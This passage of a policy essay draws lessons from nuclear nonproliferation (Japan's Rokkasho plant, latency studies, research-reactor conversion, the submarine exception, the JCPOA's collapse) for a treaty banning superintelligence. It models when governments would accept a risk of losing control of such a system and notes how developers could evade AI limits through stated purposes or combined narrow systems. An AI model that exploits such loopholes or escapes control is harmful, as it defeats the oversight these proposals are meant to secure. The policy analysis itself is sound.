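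For much of its history, the plant has been scheduled to open within about a year or two. Construction began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel, has since postponed the date 27 times, first because of equipment failures and then because of stricter safety rules after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The latest deadline is the end of March 2027, but the governor of Aomori prefecture, where the plant stands, said in May 2026 that the operator would "definitely" miss it.

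In July an official from the national energy agency told the governor that completion might be late, and the governor asked for a schedule the company could meet, according to the Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026). A September record from the Nuclear Regulation Authority, *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026), indicates that the company was still preparing its amended design application.

Even if the plant opens on time, it will take a few years to reach half its capacity. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the operator plans to separate the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030, which is more than four times what Takahama is due to use this year.

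Japan also needs American permission to reprocess spent fuel, because the United States supplied much of Japan's nuclear fuel and technology on that condition. President Carter tried to stop an earlier plant at Tokai in 1977, then let it open under restrictions after Japan objected. A 1988 agreement replaced case-by-case approval with advance consent for thirty years. The agreement has stayed in force since that term ended in 2018, but either government can end it with six months' notice.

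### Why Japan has not built a bomb

The American alliance probably explains most of Japan's restraint. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately told the American ambassador that Japan ought to have the bomb too. In January 1965 he obtained President Johnson's promise that the United States would defend Japan. Two years later Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan does not produce nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them on its territory.

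His government also commissioned a secret study, made public only in the 1990s, of whether Japan should build its own weapons. The study concluded that Japan had the technical ability but would be no safer, because a bomb would alarm its neighbours and strain the alliance. Japan would also be highly vulnerable in a nuclear exchange because it was small and most of its people lived in a few cities. The government seriously considered building weapons and decided against it because of the national interest, which largely fits Robichaud's explanation.

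The Japanese public has also opposed nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In an April 2026 *Asahi Shimbun* poll, 75% of respondents wanted to keep Japan's three non-nuclear principles and 21% wanted to revise them (Johnson 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*).

Japanese law is a fairly weak barrier to building a bomb. The Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes, but parliament could amend it. The three non-nuclear principles are a policy that parliament endorsed by resolution but did not make law, and Japanese governments have held since the 1950s that the pacifist constitution does not in itself forbid nuclear weapons. Changing the law or the policy would still take time and attract attention, which would give other countries some warning.

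Japan imports its uranium, and suppliers sell it for peaceful use only. If Japan left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build a bomb, it could lose its main ally as well as fuel for its power stations.

### Second thoughts in 2025 and 2026

Japanese politicians have recently begun to question the non-nuclear principles in public. In December 2025 an official who advises Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security caused an uproar by expressing the personal opinion that Japan should have nuclear weapons. Johnson reports that the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called in July 2026 for more open debate about the role of nuclear weapons in Japan's defence. Ministers had traditionally avoided the subject. Kommersant's *Япония позволила себе табуированную лексику* (2026) reports that China and Russia were uneasy about the change.

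Takaichi said at the Hiroshima and Nagasaki ceremonies in August that Japan "maintains" the principles, but she would not say whether the government's three main security documents would still affirm them after a revision due by the end of the year. As a cabinet minister in 2022, she had objected to similar wording. *Japan to revise national security policy, weaken postwar non-nuclear commitments* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the ruling party confirmed the timetable for the revision on 23 November.

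*Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella* (2026), an article by Takahashi Kosuke republished by nuclear-news, argues that the immediate dispute is mainly about whether to allow American nuclear-capable forces on Japanese soil. Allowing them would relax the third principle, but Japan would still have no bomb of its own. It might even make a Japanese bomb less likely, if hosting those forces restored confidence in American protection.

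The debate suggests that Japan's restraint depends on conditions that can change. Its plutonium, inspections and treaty obligations have not changed in ten years, but its neighbours are better armed and its politicians are less sure of US protection. Such protection is hard to write into an agreement, and inspectors cannot verify that it will last.

### Countries that stopped and countries that others stopped

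Brazil and Argentina held back without a protector. Their military governments each developed enrichment outside international inspection and worried about what the other was doing. In 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987. By then both had returned to civilian rule, and their presidents had started visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 they set up a joint agency that inspects both countries' plants, and both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty later that decade. Brazil still enriches uranium for reactor fuel.

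This is an encouraging precedent for two rivals who want to stop a race. However, neither country had an overwhelming advantage to protect, and relations were already improving for other reasons. Their rivalry was also mild compared with the one between the United States and China.

South Korea and Taiwan held back because the United States made them. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started a weapons programme in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the deal would endanger the alliance, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. Taiwan began its programme after China's 1964 test. The United States pressed Taiwan to stop in the 1970s, then shut the programme down in 1988 after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected with documents.

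Both governments had wanted at least the option of a bomb, so counting them as examples of voluntary restraint would be misleading. Each gave up its programme because it depended for its survival on a country that opposed the programme. Similar pressure could help enforce a ban on superintelligence in most countries, but neither the United States nor China depends on another country for its survival.

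### India's test in 1974

India was the first country to use civilian nuclear assistance to make a bomb. In the 1950s, Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel in its own plant. In May 1974 it exploded a device it called a "peaceful nuclear explosive".

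India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. India could also argue that it had kept its promises to its suppliers, because the agreements did not expressly rule out peaceful explosions. American and Soviet engineers were then studying nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas. The suppliers allowed peaceful uses but not military ones, and India chose a description that fit the permitted use. Developers could evade an AI limit in the same way if it depended on their stated purpose.

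After India's 1974 nuclear test, the CIA judged that ten more countries had both the ability and the motive to follow. According to Asterisk, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. In response to the test, exporters drew up a list of equipment that they would sell only under inspection and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States renewed its guarantees to allies, and the Soviet Union restrained its own. By 1975 the Non-Proliferation Treaty had 91 members, up from 46.

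Robichaud concludes that supporters of AI regulation should not despair if the first rules are weak, since a warning can lead governments to strengthen them. India getting the bomb was such a warning, and the world could survive it. MIRI's objection that a single breach of a superintelligence ban could be the last is especially strong here, because governments might have no chance to strengthen the rules afterward.

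### What the cross-country studies show

Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants around the world. In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), they report that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012, and that ten of them went on to do so. The other 21, about two-thirds, never built a bomb. Whitlark and Mehta count more latent countries, so the exact share depends on how researchers define a working plant.

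Other researchers have studied what countries gain from stopping short of a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent countries were less likely to be the target of military threats and clashes. If that is right, latency can give a country part of a bomb's protection, and so less reason to build one. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark were much more doubtful that latency protects a country.

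Volpe explains in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) why the benefits might be uneven. A country can use its nuclear plants to bargain, by threatening to build a bomb unless an ally or rival makes concessions. Its bargaining position is best when it is partway to a bomb, because the threat is not believable if it has barely started, and its promise to stop in return for a concession is not believable if it is almost finished.

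Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms* (2024) is the fullest study of nuclear latency. It combines statistics with case studies and finds that latency can deter attack and increase a country's influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races. The effect depends largely on whether other governments believe the country intends to hold back. Japan's plutonium worries its neighbours less than a similar stock would in a country that had hidden nuclear work, as Iran did.

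Volpe's bargaining range applies to countries that are some distance from a bomb, but under an intermediate AI limit, companies and countries with human-level AI might be very close to superintelligence. If so, their rivals would have good reason to doubt a promise to stop.

### The problem of who got the technology

The countries in the dataset did not receive enrichment technology at random. Several of the ten that built bombs acquired their plants for that purpose, and some of the others could buy theirs only because suppliers already trusted them. The dataset therefore does not show that a country given the technology has a two-thirds chance of staying peaceful.

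Suppose, as an extreme case, that all ten bomb-builders had decided on a weapon before they built their plants, and that none of the other 21 countries ever wanted one. The plants would then have had no effect on any country's decision. The overall rate of 32% would describe neither group, because the rate would be 100% in the first and zero in the second.

The real cases lie between these extremes. South Korea and Taiwan wanted the option of a bomb and gave it up under pressure. Japan and Sweden seriously considered building one but decided against it. India developed much of its nuclear industry for electricity before its leaders approved a nuclear explosion. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as alliances, wealth and disputes with neighbours. But they can't reliably measure how much a government wanted a bomb in the first place, and they have only a few dozen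 countries to study.

The same problem affects the finding about military threats. Many latent countries have powerful allies, so it is hard to tell whether enemies left them alone because of their nuclear plants or their allies.

Nuclear suppliers could favour countries that seemed unlikely to want a bomb. The companies nearest to superintelligence, by contrast, are those that have tried hardest to build more capable AI, and several have said that superintelligence is their goal. The 21 countries that held back may therefore be a poor guide to how these companies and their governments would behave.

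### Whether the same reasons would apply to superintelligence

For a country like Japan, a bomb would have added little to the American protection it already had and might have ended that protection. Whether a government would hold back from building superintelligence depends on what it expects to gain, what it expects to lose if a rival succeeds first, and how likely it thinks the system is to escape control.

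A simple model shows how these beliefs interact. Let *W* be what a government expects to gain from being first to build a superintelligence it can control, and *D* what it expects to lose if its rival is first. Let *q* be the chance that the builder loses control, which costs every country *L*. If the government holds back, the rival builds anyway with probability *s*. If the government builds first, the rival never does. Building then looks better whenever

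(1 − *q*)(*W* + *sD*) > *q*(1 − *s*)*L*

The table shows the highest risk of losing control that a government would accept when *L* is 100. *W* and *D* are equal in each column.

| Chance that the rival builds anyway | Modest advantage (*W* = *D* = 10) | Lasting advantage (*W* = *D* = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 33% |
| 50% | 23% | 60% |
| 90% | 66% | 90% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. A government that expects a modest advantage and trusts its rival would stop if it saw more than a 9% chance of losing control. One that expects a lasting advantage and is almost sure its rival will go ahead would accept a risk ten times as high, because it thinks the catastrophe will probably happen even if it holds back. As in the trust dilemma, a government's willingness to stop depends in large part on its confidence that its rival will also hold back.

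Japan's position in this model would be different because a bomb would do it more harm than good, so *W* is negative, and American protection keeps *D* low. Japan would then hold back even if there were no risk of an accident. The nuclear record mostly consists of countries in this position, so it is little evidence of how governments behave when they believe they would gain enormously.

Experts disagree about how much a country would gain from advanced AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A country planning to destroy a rival's arsenal in one strike could not test the plan in real conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or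 disconnect its systems from networks. Even a country with huge economic and military advantages could not safely invade another nuclear power.

If Fearon is right, *W* and *D* are smaller than people who expect a race assume, and restraint is easier. His argument is about human-level AI and might not hold for a system far beyond it. But even the best planner would still face the problem of testing such a strike.

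In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, a government that feared one could attack its rival's AI projects first. Miles Brundage shares this worry and also thinks the race itself leads companies to neglect safety, which would raise *q* for everyone in the model.

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, unclear period before advanced AI arrives, when governments can only guess what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, though Brundage's concern about haste counts against this unusual conclusion. Her reasoning still raises a difficulty for a limit just below superintelligence. For as long as the limit lasted, the leading countries would have systems close to it, and each would have to guess whether the others had crossed it.

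Mueller suggests three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects: protecting them, threatening retaliation, and offering rewards such as greater openness or shared technology. Such rewards are the closest equivalent to the guarantees that kept Japan and South Korea from building bombs. Countries that are ahead could give the best permitted AI to a country that agreed to stop. This might satisfy countries that are behind, but it offers little to the leading country.

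### The five powers that the treaty exempted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the five recognised nuclear powers to join without giving up their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had a strong interest in preventing other countries from getting them. They also had the means, since they could offer protection to countries that complied and withdraw it from those that did not.

In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. According to Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Robichaud distinguishes between stopping the spread of weapons to new countries, which largely worked, and limiting the arsenals of countries that already had them, which worked much less well.

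A ban on superintelligence would burden the United States and China most. Their companies are closest to building it, so they would have to stop first, and each country would lose the most if the other cheated. Countries far behind would give up little. The restraint of Japan, Brazil or South Korea is therefore good evidence about how most of the world might respond to a ban, but weak evidence about the United States and China, whose compliance matters most.

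India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty divided the world into countries that could have the bomb and countries that could not. A ban on superintelligence that applied equally to the United States and China would avoid that complaint. But countries could make a similar one if the limit let those that had already built human-level AI keep their lead while making it harder for others to catch up.

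In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of the leading countries and companies. Its members would adopt common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because governments would pay more for systems that met the standards and might exclude those that did not. Nuclear exporters cooperated in a similar way after India's test. But the cartel would regulate how members build and label military systems without stopping them from making their AI more capable.

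South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. It began dismantling them in 1989, when the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the threats that had justified the weapons were disappearing. Banning superintelligence would be easier for the United States and China in one respect, because neither would have to destroy a system it already relied on, but they would have to agree to the ban while their rivalry was still intense.

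## How close to the line civilian uses need to come

A line is easier to hold if ordinary users have no reason to go near it. When power companies and hospitals can do all they want well below the line, a government that asks to go higher attracts suspicion. If these users' work would go better just above the line, they will ask for exceptions, and inspectors will have to work out which requests are honest.

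### Fuel for power stations

Ordinary nuclear power stations don't need to come close to the line, since none needs uranium enriched to even 20%. The world has 416 working power reactors in 31 countries, and most commercial reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, according to the US Geological Survey's fact sheet *Uranium* (2026). Slightly higher enrichment would let operators get more energy from each tonne of fuel before replacing it, and the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists plants with licences for 5.5% or 6%.

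Some advanced reactors will need fuel enriched to just under 20%, which would close most of the gap between civilian uses and the line. USGS notes that companies are considering small reactors to power AI data centres, so AI growth may increase demand for this fuel.

Most countries with reactors also run them without enriching uranium themselves. About a dozen countries have working enrichment plants, and three suppliers dominate the export market: Rosatom of Russia, Orano of France, and Urenco, a British, German and Dutch consortium. The World Nuclear Association puts enrichment at about 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a country with a few reactors would save little by building its own plant.

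Relying on foreign suppliers is still a political risk. Iran part-owned Eurodif, a French enrichment plant, but did not receive all the fuel it was entitled to. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many European and American power companies tried to stop buying from Rosatom.

To reassure buyers, the IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in Kazakhstan, enough to power a large city for three years. A member state can buy from this bank if exceptional circumstances cut off its supply and it can't get fuel any other way. It must also have a full safeguards agreement and no compliance problem under consideration by the agency's board. The bank opened in 2019, and the plant that stores the uranium said nobody had asked for any, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That suggests the commercial market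 has worked, although the bank's conditions exclude the countries most likely to lose their suppliers.

### How research reactors gave up weapons-grade fuel

Research reactors were a harder case. They produce neutrons for studying materials, testing reactor parts and making isotopes. The most powerful ones need a very intense supply of neutrons from a small core, so designers used uranium enriched to 93%.

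The United States began helping reactor operators switch to fuel enriched below 20% in 1978. The core still had to hold at least as much uranium-235 as before, which takes 4.7 times as much uranium at 19.75% enrichment as at 93%. The extra uranium-238 also absorbs neutrons, so the core needs still more. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) estimates that replacing each kilogram of the old fuel takes 5.6 to 9.4 kg of the new.

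All this uranium had to fit into the same space. Enlarging the core would have moved the neutrons away from the experiments, and changing the cooling channels would have invalidated years of safety analysis. Engineers therefore made the fuel denser. A typical fuel plate contains particles of a uranium compound scattered through aluminium. Manufacturers can fill only 50% to 55% of that mixture with particles, so engineers switched to compounds with more uranium in each particle, such as uranium silicide, and many medium-power reactors converted.

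The US programme, run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had converted 111 facilities or confirmed that they had shut down by December 2025, according to NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* gives an earlier total of 109, made up of 104 reactors and five medical isotope plants. *Facts on research and implication of the conversion*, by the operators of the FRM II reactor near Munich, puts the number of reactors converted at more than 70. If both counts are right, up to a third of the 104 reactors shut down instead of converting.

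### What conversion cost, and who has not converted

Converted reactors lost little performance, partly because the programme was designed to avoid large losses. In 1980, an international study set out criteria under which neither the loss of performance nor the increase in operating costs could be "more than marginal". Operators who would have lost more could wait for better fuel, so the small losses don't show that every reactor could have converted with little loss of performance or added cost.

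Eight high-performance reactors outside Russia still use fuel enriched to 93%: five in the United States and one each in Germany, France and Belgium. The newest, FRM II, started up in 2004, a quarter of a century after the conversion programme began. Its licence required it to switch to fuel enriched below 50% by the end of 2010 if a suitable one existed, but none did. The most promising candidate, particles of a uranium-molybdenum alloy, failed in late 2004 when test plates swelled and burst.

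The operators now plan to use a solid foil of a similar alloy, which holds more uranium because it needs no aluminium between particles. TUM (2025), the Munich university that runs the reactor, announced that plates of low-enriched fuel had passed an irradiation test in Belgium, but the fuel still lacked final qualification in 2026. The operators expect FRM II to lose at most 10% of its neutrons, averaged over its instruments. The University of Missouri plans to offset the loss at its own reactor by raising the power from 10 to about 12 megawatts, according to a design study by Foyto, McKibben and colleagues.

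In 2016, the National Academies proposed a compromise in which American and European high-performance reactors would use existing silicide fuel at 45% enrichment or less, above the 20% line but well below weapons grade. All but one of the reactors could probably have done this without much harm to their work. Operators did not adopt the idea and still use fuel enriched to 93%.

Switching away from highly enriched uranium went better for medical isotopes. Doctors in the United States use technetium-99m in more than 40,000 procedures a day. Producers make it from molybdenum-99, traditionally by putting pieces of highly enriched uranium in a reactor. NNSA gave them money and technical help to switch to low-enriched uranium. The last major producer using highly enriched uranium, in Belgium, finished converting in March 2023, according to NNSA (2023). The US government had already certified in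 December 2021 that there was enough molybdenum-99 from low-enriched uranium for American patients. That certification triggered a ban on exporting highly enriched uranium for isotope production, but patients continued to get scans because the substitute was already available.

### The exception for submarines

Submarine reactors also need a lot of power from a small core, and navies want to refuel them as rarely as possible. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear explosives but not nuclear-powered submarines. Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a country without nuclear weapons suspend normal inspections of material for such permitted military uses.

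According to VCDNP (2021), a research centre in Vienna, no country had used the exception by 2021 because only countries with nuclear weapons had operated such submarines. Three countries without nuclear weapons now plan to operate them.

| Country | Planned fuel | Source of the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Highly enriched uranium, never refuelled | Sealed units from the United States and Britain |
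| Brazil | Low-enriched uranium, refuelled several times | The navy's own enrichment programme |
| South Korea | Low-enriched uranium | Domestic production, under a plan published in May 2026 |

The exception worries safeguards experts because it removes bomb material, or material that a country could enrich further, from routine checks. An inspector can't visit a submarine that is at sea for months, and navies keep their reactor designs secret. *Mitigating the Threat of Nuclear-Weapon Proliferation via Nuclear-Submarine Programs* (2019) calls the exception a "loophole". A government could say it wanted fuel for submarines and use the uranium for a bomb. *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026) raises the risk that even if Australia and Brazil are honest, their arrangements could set a precedent for a country that isn't.

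The uranium in Australia's sealed reactors is already highly enriched, but Australia will have no enrichment plant. Fuel made in South Korea would be less dangerous in itself, but *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Davenport, 2026) points out that the plant making it could also make weapons-grade uranium. The United States had long tried to keep South Korea from acquiring such a plant. *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (Alaska Native News, 2026) reports that the choice of fuel supplier was still open in November.

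Governments also disagree about who should approve the arrangements. South Korea formally asked the IAEA for talks in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November, China's ambassador told the agency's board that all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. The IAEA's director general said in 1978 that any such arrangement would go to the board, but he did not say what the board would then do.

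### Whether demand for AI levels off

Enriching uranium above about 5% is of little extra use to an ordinary power station. Demand for AI has shown no similar ceiling so far. Klyman and Piliero list "advantages that don't plateau" among features that AI has and nuclear weapons lack.

Research gives the clearest evidence that some civilian uses need capability close to the line. A system no better than an ordinary mathematician would probably not have found Claude's proof on the invariant subspace problem. Much of the value of such research comes from solving problems that the best researchers have not solved.

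Evidence from software supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The growth in Anthropic's code output and the answers to METR's survey both suggest that stronger models have been worth more to programmers, but neither shows how much more a system well beyond human level would be worth.

Commercial figures are harder to interpret. A company's revenue can grow because its models improve or because more customers discover what the old ones can do. Investment reflects what investors expect, and a data centre can earn money by serving existing models or training new ones. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its November 2026 filings that its research was accelerating, so buyers of its shares would be paying partly for models that don't exist yet. A cap would reduce the value of those shares, which gives investors a reason to oppose it. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that record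 investment had strengthened companies' incentives to find loopholes in government controls.

Society may also lose less under a cap than current demand suggests. A bank may pay for the newest model because its competitors have it, and an army may want better AI because its enemy has it. If a treaty held everyone to the same level, much of that demand would disappear. Demand for cures and scientific discoveries would remain, because a better treatment helps patients whatever other hospitals have.

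### What permitted systems could do

The lower governments set a cap, the more demand it would frustrate. A limit just below superintelligence would allow AI to do most work that skilled people do now. Many tasks, such as translating a contract or answering a customer's question, gain little from more capable AI once the answer is reliably correct. People would want AI above that limit mainly for research, cyber-defence and other fields where a better answer is always worth having. MIRI's proposed cap would frustrate much more demand, because people could keep using existing models but could not train replacements for the strongest ones.

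Horowitz and Kahn raise the possibility that open models slightly behind the leaders are good enough for most business applications and for core military work such as logistics and intelligence. They argue that this would make AI difficult to control, because useful systems would be widely available. If such models are good enough, a ban on superintelligence would also be easier to accept, because most users would already have what they need and so would lose less.

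Narrow systems, some of which MIRI would exempt from its limits, could meet part of the remaining demand. A model trained only to predict how drugs bind to proteins might speed up medical research without being able to design its own successor. The same model could help someone make a poison, which is why Klyman and Piliero object to dividing AI into peaceful and harmful systems. Relying on narrow systems therefore does more to prevent superintelligence than to prevent misuse.

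### Whether AI could have a conversion programme

An AI version of the reactor programme would redesign work that seemed to need a forbidden system so that permitted systems could do it. Governments would pay for the redesign and tighten the limit only once the substitutes worked, as the United States did with medical isotopes.

Engineers kept reactors running well by packing more low-enriched uranium into the core, which left the fuel's enrichment below 20%. The nearest AI equivalent would be to get more out of a permitted general model by giving it better tools, more reinforcement learning or more time to compute each answer. But these all make the system more capable, and capability is what the limit is supposed to restrict. OpenAI's o3, for example, had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A developer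 who converted a forbidden use this way could end up with a system as dangerous as the forbidden one.

Converting to narrow systems avoids this problem as long as those systems stay narrow. But a scientist could combine a drug model, a proof checker and a permitted general assistant to do much of what a stronger general system would do. Regulators would have to test the combination, since permitted systems might together be able to do AI research.

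No AI programme on this model has a record comparable to that of the reactors, so the case for one depends on experiments that governments or companies could run now. They could choose a sample of valuable tasks that people currently give to the strongest models, rebuild each with systems below a proposed limit, and have independent users compare the results. Four findings would support the idea:

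1. **Small losses, judged by a standard set in advance.** FRM II's operators committed themselves to losing no more than 10% of their neutrons. An AI trial would need similar figures for accuracy, cost and time.
2. **Success on the most valuable work.** The National Academies found that a few reactors used most of the highly enriched uranium, so counting conversions overstated progress. Redesigning a thousand office tasks would say little about drug discovery.
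3. **Few abandoned uses.** The trial should count work that people gave up separately from work that they converted, which the American reactor total does not do.
4. **Substitutes that remain good enough.** If users returned to the strongest general models whenever a new one came out, demand would still be pressing against the limit.

AI substitutes would be faster to develop than new reactor fuels. Each round of fuel tests takes four to six years, including irradiating the plates and examining them afterwards, while developers can rebuild and test software in weeks or months. But reactor engineers had a stable requirement to meet, because the neutrons that an experiment needed in 1978 were mostly still enough decades later. An AI substitute would have to compete with the strongest AI system permitted that year, and with what people expected from banned systems.

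## What happened when the agreement with Iran broke down

One side of a bargain may eventually stop keeping its part, and the limit then needs some other support to hold. The JCPOA is the best recent test of this, because the United States left the agreement while Iran was still observing the limits.

### From compliance to 60%

The limits took effect in January 2016, after Iran had shut down most of its centrifuges and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. For the next two years the IAEA reported that Iran was within the limits on enrichment. Iran twice went slightly over a separate cap on heavy water and then shipped out the excess.

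President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions that Iran had bargained to remove. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Britain, France and Germany stayed, but most of their large companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market.

Iran kept to the enrichment limits for another year. It then broke them openly, one step at a time, and said it would reverse each step if it got its sanctions relief back.

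| Date | Event | Highest enrichment level |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Limits and sanctions relief take effect | 3.67% |
| May 2018 | United States withdraws | 3.67% |
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds the limits on stockpile and enrichment level | About 4.5% |
| January 2021 | Iran resumes higher enrichment at Fordow | 20% |
| April 2021 | Iran responds to sabotage at Natanz | 60% |

Iran was enriching uranium to 60% within 21 months of first breaching the agreement. American officials had estimated that the agreement lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks.

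Iran also cut back monitoring. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra checks on its centrifuge workshops, and in 2022 it removed many of the IAEA's cameras. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer count the new centrifuges that Iran was making. After the IAEA's board criticised Iran in November 2024, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of 60% uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

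### The strikes of June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA completed a long investigation of four sites that Iran had never declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, it found clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme. On 12 June the agency's board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June.

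Israel started bombing on 13 June, so the visit never happened. The United States soon joined in. Murphy reports that over 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran. They argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, but the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

Both claims could be true, because a country can be close to a bomb without having decided to build one. By the IAEA's last estimate, which Murphy cites, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

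Nobody outside Iran has since verified where that uranium is. As the strikes began, Iran told the IAEA it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, and promised to explain them later.

With a stock like this, even a small hidden plant would be dangerous. For example, 200 working centrifuges, each four times as powerful as Iran's first-generation machines, would do about 720 separative work units (SWU) a year. They would need more than seven years to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium (5,360 SWU), but only about two months from 42 kg of 60% uranium (114 SWU).

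That is why the plant at Isfahan worries inspectors. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA wrote that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels that was among the targets. The agency also could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried complex near Natanz, as another place where Iran could possibly rebuild its centrifuge programme.

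### The return of sanctions

The JCPOA's negotiators had prepared for a breach. Under a procedure called snapback, any remaining party to the agreement could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was not keeping its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not block the sanctions. In 1946, Bernard Baruch had wanted punishments that no country could veto, and snapback came close to that in Iran's case.

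Britain, France and Germany started the procedure to restore UN sanctions in August 2025, shortly before their right to use it expired. Davenport (2025) reports in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* that they had offered to extend the deadline if Iran became more open about its programme, but the two sides could not agree on terms. On 26 September, nine members of the Security Council voted against a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned that weekend, although China and Russia refused to recognise them.

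Snapback restored UN sanctions, as its designers intended, but it did not restore the limits. Iran responded by saying it would suspend its cooperation with the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The United States had already imposed its own severe sanctions in 2018, so the UN sanctions added little pressure.

The IAEA's ordinary procedure was slower. Its statute requires the board to report a breach of safeguards to the Security Council, but the board repeatedly put this off to give Iran time to cooperate. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists the postponements. On 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding Iran in breach, the board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report it. The FDD, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran,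 does not expect China and Russia to support new penalties in the Security Council (*IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council*, 2026).

### The war of 2026

Iran and the United States negotiated again in early 2026. According to *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, Wall Street Journal, 2026), American negotiators demanded that Iran dismantle its sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent terms. Iran refused, but its offers included pausing enrichment for some years or lowering the enrichment level to 1.5%.

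That round ended on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran struck back at targets that included Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, by targeting ships. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April, and the two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June.

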